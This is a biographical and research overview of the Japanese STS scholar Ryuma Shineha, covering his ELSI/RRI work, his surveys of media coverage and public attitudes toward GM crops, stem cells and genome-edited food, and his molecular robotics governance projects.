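# Ryuma Shineha: career and research in science and technology studies

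## Training, posts and field of work

Ryuma Shineha (標葉隆馬, born 1982) is a Japanese scholar of science and technology studies and science policy. He has been an associate professor at Keio University's Graduate School of Media Design since April 2025. Shineha trained in the life sciences at Kyoto University. He now studies how the public, the press, officials and scientists discuss new technologies, and how these groups might make decisions about them together. Keio describes his main theme as the "responsible governance of science and technology" and lists media analysis, social surveys, public dialogue, observation and policy analysis among his methods.

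### The field and its vocabulary

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social-science study of how people make, use, discuss and govern science and technology. Its scholars may work in a laboratory, a newspaper archive or a ministry, but they study the human activity around the science.

The acronym ELSI, for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises, comes from a research programme that the United States started in 1990, when it launched the project to decode the human genome. Its purpose was to let researchers foresee the project's effects on society and respond in advance. Japanese researchers took up such work in the life and medical sciences. Atsuo Kishimoto, who directs an ELSI centre at Osaka University, recounts this history in the university's *ELSI Co-creation research utilizing knowledge from the humanities and social sciences*. He argues that every emerging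 technology now needs ELSI research, from early research through to everyday use.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach that brings foresight, public values and affected groups into research while researchers can still change it. In *萌芽的科学技術に関わるELSI／RRIアセスメントのアプローチ構築*, a conference paper on assessing emerging technologies, Shineha (2021) uses the definition by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who describe RRI as taking care of the future through the collective management of science and innovation now. Under this approach, researchers should anticipate the broad effects of their work, include many kinds of people, respond to what those people tell them, and reflect on their own assumptions. They should also include different framings, meaning different choices about which aspects of an issue count as the problem. Shineha traces RRI to lessons from the disputes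 over genetically modified organisms. It then developed through discussions of "responsible development" in American nanotechnology programmes, and British scientists and social scientists later tried it out in a national roadmap for synthetic biology.

RRI therefore contains ELSI, but differs in how early the work starts and who does it. Shineha uses the phrase "post-ELSI" for an arrangement in which social scientists and laboratory scientists produce knowledge together, instead of social scientists commenting on research whose direction others have already set. His slides on regenerative medicine, *再生医療とELSI・メディア・コミュニケーション* (Shineha, 2020), list what this requires, following rules of thumb that Andrew Balmer and colleagues drew from British synthetic biology. Scholars from the humanities must take on unfamiliar roles, which takes time and carries some risk. Both sides have to talk openly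 about the goals they do not share, which helps the collaboration last. They also need to respect each other's expertise and be alert to who holds power. Although the two terms can be clearly distinguished in principle, Shineha mostly writes "ELSI/RRI" and draws "ELSI/RRI topics" from a single set of media data and workshops.

Shineha also makes a more pragmatic case for RRI. In Osaka University's *Examining innovation as a “human endeavor” from scientific and sociological perspectives*, a profile partly in his own words, he says innovation needs research breakthroughs, people who can articulate the new values that come out of them, and rules for putting them to use. He argues that a country that competes in research cannot neglect any of these. This argument probably helps persuade ministries and companies. It fits a little awkwardly with the language of care, since the rules that help a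 country compete may not be the ones that affected people would choose.

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it. Shineha works mainly with the "real-time" kind, which is done while the technology is still being researched. From 2017 to 2019 he held a government grant of 2.9 million yen to develop it. In his report to the funder, *メディア分析による萌芽的科学技術のリアルタイム・テクノロジーアセスメントの研究*, Shineha (2020) wrote that the project used quantitative and qualitative media analysis to work out a form of "early warning and communication" for fields such as regenerative medicine.

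### From biology to the study of science

Shineha graduated in applied life sciences from Kyoto University's Faculty of Agriculture in 2006. He received his doctorate from the university's Graduate School of Biostudies in March 2011, according to a lecture biography published by the Science Council of Japan. Although the doctorate is in life science, his thesis is social research. *生命科学における「科学・技術・社会」* examines Japan's debate over genetically modified organisms. His examiners held the oral examination on 31 January 2011 and found that the results mattered for the relation between science and society beyond the life sciences.

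By his own account, as related by Osaka University, Shineha began in biotechnology and "at a certain point" realised that science and technology are also "human endeavors". He has studied them as a social phenomenon ever since. He doesn't say when this change happened, but the thesis shows it was well before 2011.

The 2020 slides open by presenting science and technology as a human activity that Shineha studies from three angles. Science policy covers what governments fund and how they evaluate research. STS covers the competing framings of a technology and the communication around it. RRI covers the assessment of its effects. If science is something people do, then careers, funding rules and newspaper coverage help to shape it, and a researcher can investigate all of them. His interest in research evaluation follows from the same premise as his work on stem cells and modified crops. In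 November 2014 he gave an invited talk on competition, policy and evaluation in science, under a title that translates roughly as "What I have seen from beside the laboratory". A 39-page article on how Japan evaluates the humanities and social sciences followed in 2017.

The talk and the article both appear in KAKEN, the database of government research grants maintained by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. KAKEN is also the best guide to Shineha's early posts. It lists him as an assistant professor at SOKENDAI, the Graduate University for Advanced Studies, in 2013 and 2014, a lecturer at Seijo University from 2015, and an associate professor there from 2018. These years come from his grant records, so he may well have joined SOKENDAI before 2013. His SOKENDAI post was in a section devoted to "science and society", according to the biographical note that opens Osaka University's *Interview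 with a Researcher at the ELSI Center* (2021). At Seijo, within a few years of his doctorate in biology, he was working among humanities scholars in the Faculty of Arts and Literature.

From 2013 to 2015, Shineha led his first grant-funded project, a study of how Japanese newspapers covered stem cell research. He moved from SOKENDAI to Seijo during the project. He also joined projects led by others. Go Yoshizawa's project, in 2013 and 2014, dealt with the "loose governance of life". Togo Tsukahara's, from 2016 to 2020, examined two ideas from the theory of science policy: "trans-science", meaning questions that scientists can pose but cannot settle by science alone, and "post-normal science", meaning inquiry where facts are uncertain, values are disputed and decisions are urgent.

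Shineha received his doctorate in the same month as the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident that struck eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Part of his research covers media coverage of that disaster and the social vulnerabilities behind it, which an English biography from the Science Council of Japan describes as his "life work". He collects and analyses the accounts of people who lived through the disaster. He told Osaka University that he worries that media attention fixes an image of an event. In his view, stories that fit the image become stereotypes, writers discard what does not suit their own framing, and some things are never told. He has examined archives of the 2011 disaster to see whether they could also record "what will not be spoken".

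Shineha holds that this belongs with the rest of his work, because how people remember a disaster, and the weaknesses it exposes, can inform debate about research in areas such as climate-control technology. In the profile he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. The connection between disasters and new technology is more concrete in a 2025 study, with Shinichiro Nakamura and others, of how flood forecasts with long lead times would affect disaster response and society in Nagano. The study appears in his laboratory's list of recent publications, *2025年4月の慶應KMD移籍以降、本研究室から出た/出版が確定した論文・著作*.

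### The ELSI Center at Osaka

In April 2020 Shineha moved to Osaka University as an associate professor at its Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (the ELSI Center), which the university founded that month. Its director, Kishimoto, says the center is needed because of the gap between technology and law. Sometimes the public rejects what a company does even though it obeys every existing rule, and sometimes the law has not caught up with the technology and offers no guidance. Kishimoto argues that innovation needs its own "socio-cultural technology", meaning the tools, know-how and procedures for dealing with ELSI. More and more businesses have adopted ethical principles for AI, but many have no person or department in charge of ethics.

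Companies began consulting the centre as soon as it opened. Osaka University reports that, in joint projects, the centre's staff have written codes of conduct and privacy policies for data use and carried out privacy impact assessments, which examine how a project would affect people's personal information. They have also built training courses, improved companies' procedures for ethical review, drawn up AI principles and checklists, and run public workshops. The centre shares its know-how as well as its findings, and the director wants to turn that know-how into explicit methods others can use.

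Kishimoto's own publications deal with how to spot emerging risks and how to think about safety when reducing one danger increases another. Shineha brought the study of media, public attitudes and science policy. The two had worked together before the centre existed. An Osaka University publication list (2022) includes articles from 2017 and 2018 that they wrote with Yusuke Inoue, Tsunakuni Ikka and Yoshimi Yashiro on communication about regenerative medicine.

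The joint projects at the centre that Kishimoto describes grew out of the needs of businesses, while Shineha led a project there that started from fields of research, including regenerative medicine, genome editing, synthetic biology and molecular robotics, and compared the issues each one raises. It began in September 2020 with money from the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), the part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency that funds work on technology and society. Colleagues at the centre helped with the public side of such work. In a talk, one of them, Mizumachi (2023), describes a path rather like Shineha's, from forest ecology in a faculty of agriculture to science communication. The talk's title, *ELSIに関する研究や実践に伴走する*, is a comparison of the centre's role to running alongside other people's research.

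Shineha stated the purpose of his work most plainly in his 2021 interview with Osaka University. He uses "responsible governance of science and technology" to mean designing the mechanism a society needs for making decisions about new research and about the problems that arise when people apply its results. He expects public trust in research to grow as a result of building this mechanism.

He also spoke frankly about the young researchers on his team. Some would prefer to do only scholarship, and he wanted to support them, but he thought they should know how harsh academic careers have become and should each have a strategy for surviving. He sees usefulness and curiosity as compatible. Borrowing two German words familiar from the sociologist Max Weber, he said that research can be both an everyday business ("Sache") and a calling ("Beruf"), and that scholars protect academia when each finds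 a way to pursue both. This pragmatic position leaves it largely to individuals to cope with the harsh conditions, which is a little surprising in someone who studies how policy and evaluation produce them. He did address the institutional side elsewhere, leading a government-funded project from 2021 to 2023 that reconsidered, from the standpoint of RRI, how to assess the impact of research.

Shineha also took on national roles during his Osaka years. By 2024 he was vice-chair of the Young Academy of Japan, the section for younger researchers within the Science Council of Japan, the national body that represents the country's scientists. He was also vice-chair of the subcommittee that ran the council's 2024 international conference on science and technology for sustainability, and the council listed him as a keynote speaker. He chaired the committee responsible for Japan's guidelines on AI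 that uses brain data, which were published in January 2024.

### Keio and the KEIO-RRI Center

Shineha left Osaka for Keio in April 2025. Some listings still give his Osaka title, and NII's grants database dates it from 2021 to 2025, but those entries derive from grants he held there. His laboratory's page, *Project PI (Principle Investigator)*, lists Osaka among his past posts and Keio as his only current one. Keio lists a 2026 course of his named after his research theme, "Responsible Research and Innovation".

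On 13 May 2026 the university announced the KEIO-RRI Center, a research centre with the same theme inside its Global Research Institute. Its press release, *慶應義塾大学グローバルリサーチインスティテュートに「責任ある研究・イノベーション（KEIO-RRI）」センターを設置* (2026), lists biotechnology, AI, robotics, food technology and disaster technology as fields in which researchers, citizens, officials and companies should create knowledge together. The centre's staff would first conduct empirical studies of a field, then design meetings where people deliberate over guidelines, and use the results in rules, policy proposals and teaching. Keio also wants to develop a Japanese model of RRI and present it abroad, because the idea has so far grown mainly out of European debates.

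Keio says its research centre is the first in Japan to take up RRI directly and put the term in its name. The claim covers only centres with RRI in their names, and Shineha had already been running RRI projects at Osaka for years under the older label of ELSI. The name still has some practical weight because, by Keio's account, RRI is not yet an established part of how institutions in Japan work.

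Keio University's *Research Center on Responsible Research and Innovation* (2026) lists three members of the centre, all associate professors at the Graduate School of Media Design. Shineha is the principal investigator. Shutaro Takeda works on energy engineering and sustainability science, and Shota Nagayama works on quantum computing and informatics. Neither colleague comes from the life sciences, which supply most of the fields the centre proposes to study, so it will depend on outside partners for that expertise, much as Shineha's earlier projects did. Its listed operating period is 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, a single Japanese fiscal year.

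## Studies of media coverage and public attitudes

### Genetically modified crops

During his doctorate at Kyoto, Shineha studied how Japan's newspapers and government committees dealt with genetically modified (GM) organisms. For *Analysis of Japanese newspaper articles on genetic modification* (2008), Shineha, Hibino and Kato searched the archives of the Asahi and the Yomiuri, the two largest-circulation dailies, for terms such as "GM food" and "transgenic". They found 4,867 articles published between 1984 and 2006.

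They analysed the texts with KH Coder, a free program that counts words in Japanese. From the most frequent words in each year they chose 45, among them "cancer", "labeling" and "rice". They then used a statistical technique called multiple correspondence analysis to map the words according to which ones tended to occur in the same articles, and plotted each year's average position on the map. The years fall into three groups. Until 1996 the newspapers wrote mostly about medical and industrial uses. Around 1997 they turned to food, and around 2003 to plant research, especially the growing of GM rice in open fields. In the Asahi, the share of analysed articles that mentioned labelling rose from 3.4% in the first period to 32.8% in the second, then fell to 8.1% in the third.

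Coverage turned to food just after the health ministry approved GM soybeans, corn and canola in 1996, and about when consumer groups began to campaign against them. The researchers do not claim to know whether the press influenced public opinion or the reverse. They are more confident about the later turn, which they take as a sign that unease over GM food had eased. That fits the Asahi, where the share of articles mentioning "anxieties" fell from 24.9% to 13.6%, better than the Yomiuri, where it rose slightly from 22.5% to 24.2%. Some of the worry had probably shifted from eating GM food to growing it in test fields, since the later articles often dealt with fears about spreading pollen. Word counts can't show whether unease had eased, because an article that dismisses a fear uses the same word as one that expresses it. The researchers acknowledge that judging the tone of coverage needs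 another method.

"Public engagement" was one of the 45 terms, and it appeared in no more than 4.4% of either newspaper's articles in any period. Officials were discussing it much more. For *Public engagement in Japanese policy-making* (2009), Shineha and Kato read the minutes of the expert committees that prepared Japan's 2003 laws on GM organisms and food safety. Such committees seldom raised the subject before 2001. That year, Japan found its first case of mad cow disease, which badly damaged trust in the government's handling of food, and two-way communication with the public became a regular theme.

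The minutes also show that some participants thought little of the results. A consumer representative complained that official replies to public comments looked cut and pasted. A sociologist said that quite a few people regarded the 2000 consensus conference, where lay people deliberated on GM crops, as "a ritual to justify government decisions". Public meetings drew mainly local officials, company staff and journalists, and few of the farmers and consumers they were meant for. Shineha and Kato conclude that public engagement had no impact on policy, partly because Japan had no system for evaluating its results. Their evidence shows most clearly that participants felt ignored. To show that the public's comments changed nothing, someone would have to compare them with successive drafts of the laws.

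### Stem cells in the newspapers

In 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University created human induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are ordinary body cells returned to a state from which they can grow into many kinds of tissue. They raised great hopes for regenerative medicine, which uses cells to repair or replace damaged tissue, and the Japanese press covered them heavily. Shineha (2016), in *Attention to Stem Cell Research in Japanese Mass Media*, examined how newspapers treated ethics in their coverage, using about 7,400 articles from 1994 to 2013. According to Shineha's 2020 slides, 2,929 came from the Yomiuri, 2,289 from the Mainichi and 2,190 from the Asahi.

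The study used co-word analysis, in which software draws a network linking words that occur together. Its results therefore do not depend on a reader's judgement of what each article was about. Links between "ethics" and many different words show that journalists are raising ethics in many kinds of stem cell story, while only a few links show that it has become a separate topic or a passing remark. After 2007, the number and variety of links to ethics-related keywords fell rapidly, and the words "egg" and "guidelines" changed position in the network. Shineha calls this the "peripheralization" of ELSI, meaning that ethical, legal and social issues moved to the edge of the discussion while the science stayed at its centre.

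Part of the drop may have been reasonable. Research on embryonic stem cells destroys embryos and iPS cells avoid this, so reporters had less reason to write about eggs and embryos. But other issues remained, including donors' privacy, safety standards and patients who travel abroad for unproven treatments. Shineha objects that coverage no longer matched the actual state of ELSI, and he expects the mismatch to seriously affect which questions the public thinks worth asking. The study did not test this prediction, because it analysed newspapers and did not examine their readers.

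In September 2008, Shineha and others surveyed 14,908 members of the Asahi newspaper's readers' club. Of these, 87.3% had heard of regenerative medicine and 73.7% had heard of iPS cells, the human version of which had been announced less than a year earlier. Members of a newspaper's club presumably follow the news more closely than most people, and having heard of iPS cells does not mean knowing what they do.

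### What scientists want to tell and what the public wants to know

Shineha worked with Yusuke Inoue, Tsunakuni Ikka, Atsuo Kishimoto and Yoshimi Yashiro on a survey of the public and of the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine. *A Comparative Analysis of Attitudes on Communication Toward Stem Cell Research* (2018) reports answers from 2,160 members of the public, collected in October and early November 2015, and from 1,115 members of the society, collected between December 2015 and March 2016. Members of the public chose up to five things they wanted to know about regenerative medicine, and society members chose up to five things they wanted to tell people about it. Both groups also chose up to three conditions they considered most important for its social acceptance.

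The public cared most about what would happen once treatments existed: their cost, how risks and accidents would be handled, and who would be responsible. The scientists put more weight on scientific validity, how the treatments work, and why they are needed.

Scientists in the survey most wanted to explain how laboratory-grown cells are made and tested in trials. But if a patient fell ill because of such cells, the family would still not know who would treat the complication, who would pay for it, or whom to hold to account. Shineha concludes that scientists should also explain which problems existing rules and compensation schemes cover and which they do not. He cites a compensation arrangement between the society and the insurer Mitsui Sumitomo as a partial answer to the public's concern about responsibility, though he doubts that voluntary efforts will be enough without more help from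 government. Scientists would also need to learn more before they could explain these matters, because the survey found that many of them knew little about the relevant institutions or past incidents.

The two groups answered different questions, so the survey is better evidence of a mismatch in communication than of a clash of values. A biologist may offer to explain mechanisms because he or she is qualified to do so, while privately caring a good deal about liability. For someone planning a public lecture, the mismatch is what matters. In a conference abstract on the same research, Shineha extends the point to government, arguing that a policy of promoting communication without addressing the mismatch has a serious flaw.

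In *Science communication in regenerative medicine*, Shineha, Inoue and colleagues (2017) asked the same society members about talking to the public. Some 96% thought it important or relatively important, and 77% felt positive or relatively positive about taking part, so unwillingness does not seem to be the main obstacle. Lack of time was a hurdle for 62.0% of the keenest group and 81.4% of the most reluctant. About half of each group complained that nobody evaluates such work, which suggests that scientists gain little professionally from doing it. More than 70% of every group also blamed the "apathy of audience". That complaint looks doubtful given the 2018 results, since people who want to hear about costs and accidents could easily seem apathetic during a talk on cell biology.

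Half of the scientists gave very high priority to communicating with policymakers and 46.3% to patients and patient groups, but only 10.5% to the general public. They trusted the mass media less than the public did and were more likely to think that the media influence people. Among the public respondents, 87.2% got their news of regenerative medicine from television and 78.0% from newspapers, so scientists who avoid journalists give up the main way of reaching the public.

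More than 70% of the public respondents favoured regenerative medicine, yet about half opposed creating human-animal chimeras, animals that contain human cells and might one day grow organs for transplant. Researchers were much more accepting of chimeras. The kind of animal made little difference, and Kyoto University reported that the public's level of acceptance had not changed in three years. Shineha argues that a donor who agrees to "research" in general may not have agreed to chimera research, so consent forms should let people set conditions on later uses of their cells.

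### Six countries compared

In *A comparative analysis of attitudes toward stem cell research and regenerative medicine*, Shineha, Inoue and Yashiro (2022) examined whether Japanese attitudes were unusual by putting many of the same questions to people in Japan, South Korea, the United States, Britain, Germany and France. They surveyed 100 people in each country online in September 2018, including only university graduates to reduce the effect of differences in education.

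Over 97% of the Japanese respondents had heard of iPS cells, far more than in any other country surveyed, but only 9% said they could trust what experts say about the safety and effects of regenerative medicine. The figure was 6% in South Korea and 20% to 29% in the other four countries. In Japan 41% chose "I cannot decide", as did 35% in South Korea. Both countries had had notorious cases of fabricated stem cell research, the Hwang Woo-suk affair in South Korea and the STAP cell affair in Japan. The researchers suspect that these cases are connected to the responses, though they did not test this.

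Respondents most wanted to know about risks in every country except the United States, where they most wanted to know about benefits. Only 9% of Japanese respondents asked about benefits, compared with 56% in Britain, and 47% of Japanese respondents asked about the cost of care. One explanation is that the Japanese press had already covered benefits so much that people felt they knew about them. In Japan, 61% chose experts' ability to deal with risks and accidents as a condition for acceptance, while 51% in France chose the credibility of the institutions doing the research and 51% in Britain chose regulation to prevent misuse.

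With 100 people per country, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the sample is random. The Japanese and British figures on benefits are too far apart for chance to explain, but the difference between 9% and 6% on trust could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the survey a pilot and present it as a rough guide.

### Genome-edited food

Genome editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. Shineha returned to the subject of his doctorate with research on this technology, which Japan regulates more lightly than older GM crops. For *A comparative analysis of attitudes toward genome-edited food among Japanese public* (2024), Shineha, Takeda and colleagues surveyed 4,000 members of the public and 398 experts online between 21 February and 2 April 2020. They recruited the experts through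 the mailing lists of the Japanese Society of Genome Editing and related groups.

Asked whether they agreed with eating genome-edited food, 60.8% of public respondents were undecided. On whether society would accept it, 43.6% were undecided and the rest split almost evenly. The researchers describe this as a "wait-and-watch" attitude and contrast it with the plainly negative response to GM food in earlier Japanese surveys. The table gives some of the answers on what the public wanted to know, what experts wanted to tell them, and what each group thought important for acceptance.

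| Topic or condition | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Want to know / want to tell** | | |
| Risk | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Measures for safety | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| Mechanism | 41.4% | 60.3% |
| Benefit | 34.5% | 77.9% |
| Cost | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| Industrial possibilities | 11.2% | 41.7% |
| **Important for acceptance** | | |
| Seriousness of potential risks | 44.1% | 27.6% |
| Scientific validation | 24.1% | 41.0% |
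| Whether society needs it | 21.8% | 56.8% |

The pattern resembles the stem cell results, but the gap between the public and experts is narrower in places. The same five topics topped both groups' lists, in a different order. Over 40% of the public wanted to know how genome editing works, so basic explanation has a larger place here than in regenerative medicine. On labels, 65.2% of the public and 51.3% of the experts wanted them to be mandatory.

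For anyone planning to communicate about genome-edited food, the most useful result is how attitudes differed with trust in experts. Only 17.3% said they could trust experts on the food's safety, and 30.5% said they could not. Scientific validation mattered for acceptance to about half of those with the most trust, but to just 6.8% of those with the strongest distrust. More scientific evidence will therefore appeal mainly to people who already trust scientists. Those with less trust tended to ask about regulation, ethics and what would be done about harmful effects. These differences support Shineha and colleagues' warning against treating the public as a "monolith".

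Shineha also co-authored a 2023 study, led by Kohei Takeda, that compared Japanese attitudes to five alternative proteins. Osaka University lists it with the genome-editing survey as part of his research on food. The genome-editing survey left open why people react so differently to technologies that look alike to a scientist, and comparing products bears on that question. He has since compared public and specialist attitudes to brain information as well.

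### What such surveys cannot show

The six-country and food surveys both drew their public samples from Rakuten Insight, a company that recruits people for online questionnaires. Having equal numbers of men and women in each age group does not make such a sample representative, because people who sign up for surveys may differ from others in other ways. The food sample had higher incomes than the Japanese average. Shineha and colleagues accept that they could not avoid sampling bias and do not claim that their samples are statistically representative, especially the experts, who volunteered. They answer this concern better in the six-country paper, where they point out that their 100 Japanese respondents ranked the topics in much the same order as the 2,160 people in the earlier survey, whom a research company had selected from candidates for home-visit surveys at 200 locations. This agreement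 is reassuring about the Japanese sample, but they had no earlier survey to check the other five countries against.

Low prior knowledge is a harder problem for the food survey, in which 28.0% of respondents had never heard of genome-edited food and another 55.7% had heard of it but knew little about it. The researchers had little choice but to show the public a short explanation before the questions. But in earlier Japanese research that they cite, information about how breeding technologies work raised people's estimates of the benefits and lowered their estimates of the risks. Some respondents may have formed their opinions only after reading the explanation. The large undecided share is probably the most dependable finding, because one would expect people new to a subject to be undecided.

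The wording of the options matters too. On regulation, 55.1% of the public wanted standards that bring risk "as close to zero as possible", while 79.6% of experts wanted "scientifically reasonable standards". A person could consistently want both, and few experts would choose an option that seems to leave science out. A fixed list also misses any concern that nobody thought to include. The workshops in Shineha's later funded projects help with this because participants can raise their own topics. At one on regenerative medicine, someone wondered whether staying healthy longer would mean having to work longer.

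Finally, people who say they agree with eating a food may not buy it. Genome-edited tomatoes and fish went on sale in Japan only after the 2020 survey, so respondents were judging products they could not yet buy. The researchers acknowledge this timing problem and call for continued monitoring of attitudes. Monitoring would show whether opinions have shifted, but sales figures or observed choices would be a better test of what people do.

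### Stories of the 2011 disaster

In *History and lessons of science communication*, Shineha and Tanaka review research on media coverage of the 2011 disaster. They stress that the nuclear accident drew attention away from the earthquake and tsunami, even though the tsunami devastated long stretches of coast far from the plant.

His 2023 article "What could be spoken?", published in the *Korean Journal of the History of Science*, examines how such an imbalance affects memory. It develops his concern that fixed media images crowd out other stories. According to Osaka University, he thinks part of the problem is the power that any author has over other people's accounts, and that must include researchers who collect testimony. He also thinks fixed images do practical harm, because a society that holds on to them leaves itself less room for progress.

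He explores a remedy in the form of an archive that also preserves the lessons the familiar stories leave out. His argument is based partly on his own experience and observation, and is more of an interpretation than a measured result. Such omissions would be hard to measure, because there is no earlier coverage to compare with when an experience was never reported. The decline of ethics in stem cell coverage was visible because newspapers had once discussed it.

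## Projects on responsible research and innovation

Shineha's surveys show where scientists and the public differ over a technology, but scientists can use such findings only if they hear about them before their plans are fixed. He led two RISTEX projects that aimed to get these findings to scientists in time. In the first, from October 2017 to March 2021, his team worked mainly with researchers in molecular robotics, who build machines from molecules such as DNA. In the second, from September 2020 to March 2024, the team tried to turn the method into a general model for assessing new fields of science.

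### Assessing a technology that nobody was talking about

The American policy scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz set out real-time technology assessment in 2002. Analysts gather possible issues from media debate, past controversies and research trends, then offer the public several options. Shineha's team first analysed media coverage, then compared how experts and the public understood the issues, asked specialists about risks that only they could spot, and finally brought people together to discuss the results. In the University of Edinburgh's *Participant perspectives on Responsible Research & Innovation*, he explains that the media analysis and the work with specialists help show how particular visions of a new science come to dominate in society.

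The first step was difficult because the press hardly ever mentioned molecular robotics. The team therefore split the field's technical terms into familiar parts, such as "molecule" and "robotics", and looked for the words that Twitter users most often wrote alongside them, which included "nano", "device" and "system". Some users wrote about "nanorobots", but none wrote about "molecular robots". The team guessed that the public would see molecular robots as a kind of nanotechnology, so it studied newspaper coverage of nanotechnology instead.

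Coverage of nanotechnology in five national newspapers peaked in 2002 and then shifted from basic research to business. Shineha identifies reports on the United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative as one trigger. He concludes that a policy announced abroad could lead Japanese newspapers to treat molecular robotics as an industry while it is still laboratory science. The few articles that mentioned risk dealt mostly with research suggesting that carbon nanotubes might cause cancer because they are shaped like asbestos fibres. Studies of foreign newspapers had found fears of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything, but these didn't appear in the Japanese papers. Some articles instead contained echoes of *kōgai* (industrial pollution). Molecular roboticists hope to put their devices into bodies and perhaps into farmland, so the team advised them to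 expect questions about pollution.

This inference has many steps and rests on a few word associations. The RISTEX evaluators of Shineha's first project doubted that media analysis always works for a field this new, and suggested publicising the research first and then studying how people react. Their suggestion seems sensible, but the stand-in was of some use. According to Shineha, the concern about pollution was connected with what members of the public later raised in discussions of molecular robots.

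The work with specialists produced more direct results. In interviews and workshops, the team told molecular roboticists about earlier disputes over technologies such as GM crops and asked them what problems their own field might face. Some realised that their devices might fall under the Cartagena Act, Japan's law on GM organisms, and might eventually push the government to widen it. They also repeatedly raised "dual use", the possibility that someone could turn peaceful research into a weapon. Not all the participants knew the basic rules on the subject, so the team wrote them a review of the relevant treaties and laws.

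That review became one of the "ELSI Notes", a series of working papers that Osaka's ELSI Center later adopted as part of its regular work. By early 2021 the project had published or was preparing ten of them, five on molecular robotics and five on brain science and AI. The team wrote some in response to requests from scientists. When molecular roboticists wanted to include research ethics in the judging of BIOMOD, an international student competition in their field, the team drafted criteria for them.

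For the discussion step, Shineha and the media scholar Mikihito Tanaka planned an online platform, NutShell, where experts could debate semi-anonymously. Users could endorse the logic of a comment separately from its opinion, and journalists would eventually be able to read the debates. The reviewers who selected the project suggested using an existing service such as Facebook, but the team built its own because an existing service would have limited discussion to the forms its designers had planned for. By January 2021 it had only a test version, and the evaluators pointed out that the risk had been foreseeable. During the second project the team abandoned NutShell because it ran too slowly for frequent use and similar services had appeared during the pandemic. Seven team members tried the chat service Discord instead, and found that a format for frank, personal comments on a science article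 worked better than one for detached commentary.

### The molecular robotics principles

Shineha co-wrote *Responsible innovation in molecular robotics in Japan* (Yoshizawa, van Est and colleagues, 2018), which describes molecular robotics as an effort to build artificial molecular systems that can adapt to their surroundings, organise themselves and evolve. Researchers in Japan had taken the lead in the field over the previous decade, so they could not adopt rules from a country that was further ahead.

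Akihiko Konagaya of the Tokyo Institute of Technology led a parallel RISTEX project that produced a set of ethical principles for the field. Naoto Kawahara of Kyushu University led the drafting. Shineha's team advised them and supplied the ELSI Notes and "issue maps", diagrams of the problems that scientists had raised in the workshops. The drafters consulted these maps repeatedly. About 40 people attended a workshop on the field's ethical and social issues in February 2018, about 60 attended a lunchtime conference session that October, and around 100 attended the field's annual research meeting in March 2019, where the principles were on the agenda. Members of the public had a clearer part in five online dialogues held between October 2020 and February 2021, each with about 15 participants.

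Komiya, Shineha and Kawahara (2022) argue in *Practice of responsible research and innovation in the formulation and revision* that the creation and acceptance of the principles show "the emergence of scientific autonomy", meaning that scientists were starting to govern their own field. All three had a stake in that conclusion, since Ken Komiya is a molecular roboticist, Kawahara led the drafting, and Shineha's team advised on it.

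The scientists' next steps are better evidence of a change. Konagaya's group wanted to develop environmental and agricultural uses in Hokkaido, Japan's main farming region. Its members had learned from working with Shineha's team that people there had argued at length over GM crops and mad cow disease, so they decided they needed to talk to the public first. They asked the team to introduce them to someone who could help, and the team put them in touch with a Hokkaido University researcher who had organised public dialogues on GM crops.

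Komiya then led his own project from October 2021 to March 2025. According to JST's *Development of an RRI Practice Model for Molecular Robotics*, the project's researchers planned to discuss the future of molecular robots with citizens, write RRI guidelines for their field and anticipate issues affecting particular research topics. Komiya wanted to update the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists debated limits on their own experiments with recombinant DNA.

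Scientists and Shineha's team also spent eight days over two years talking to visitors at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo. Team members filmed the conversations and noticed that a visitor can safely assume that the scientist is an expert, while the scientist has to guess what the visitor knows from clues such as age and education. A wrong guess can disrupt the conversation. The team drew up a list of 18 kinds of issue from the online dialogues. The roboticists particularly valued the "life course" of a molecular robot, which sets out the issues that arise at each stage of its existence. By 2024 work had begun on guidelines for basic research covering the issues found in this way.

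The evaluators agreed that the first project had a large effect on molecular roboticists, but they could not tell whether it had affected citizens or policymakers. The scientists who took part were also basic researchers, and the developers who eventually turn their work into products may never have heard from the farmers and museum visitors.

Self-government also has a longer history, which Shineha has studied with British and Japanese colleagues. *Histories of “responsibility” in Japan and the UK*, by Smith, Fujigaki and colleagues, describes how scientists have used the word "responsibility" strategically since the early twentieth century to promote their own view of how science should relate to society. After the Second World War, Japanese physicists helped to define scientific responsibility internationally, speaking for the only country to have suffered nuclear bombing. The group, whose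 full paper appeared in 2026, warns that scientists who accept one kind of responsibility may be shielding themselves from another. This warning also applies to molecular robotics. In interviews and meetings, Shineha's team had observed the field's researchers drawing boundaries around what should count as a risk, and he started a separate project, funded by the Toyota Foundation, to study how they did it.

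### One method for five fields

The second project covered regenerative medicine, genome editing, synthetic biology, molecular robotics and neuroscience. It aimed to separate the issues that any new technology raises from those specific to one field. Shineha's final report, *萌芽的科学技術をめぐる RRI アセスメントの体系化と実装*, describes a preliminary analysis of 37,009 newspaper articles on regenerative medicine, GM organisms, genomes and brain science. The team also ran surveys and workshops. It used the same methods on regenerative medicine, genome-edited food and neuroscience, which allowed it to compare the three directly.

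People in every field were concerned with managing high expectations and building governance that can adapt as the science changes, but they disagreed from field to field about what that governance should emphasise. One might have guessed such general concerns in advance, so the differences are more useful to anyone writing rules.

Workshop participants often discussed whether genome-edited food was "natural", but they used the word in several senses. The team followed this up with online focus groups, in which 12 people, three at a time, sent in pictures of vegetables that seemed natural or unnatural to them and explained their choices. They turned out to be using "unnatural" to express discomfort with the newness of a technology. If that is right, a company would not address its customers' real concern by proving that its tomato could have arisen through ordinary mutation. Twelve people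 are too few to settle the matter, but a questionnaire that only asked about "naturalness" would probably have missed this meaning.

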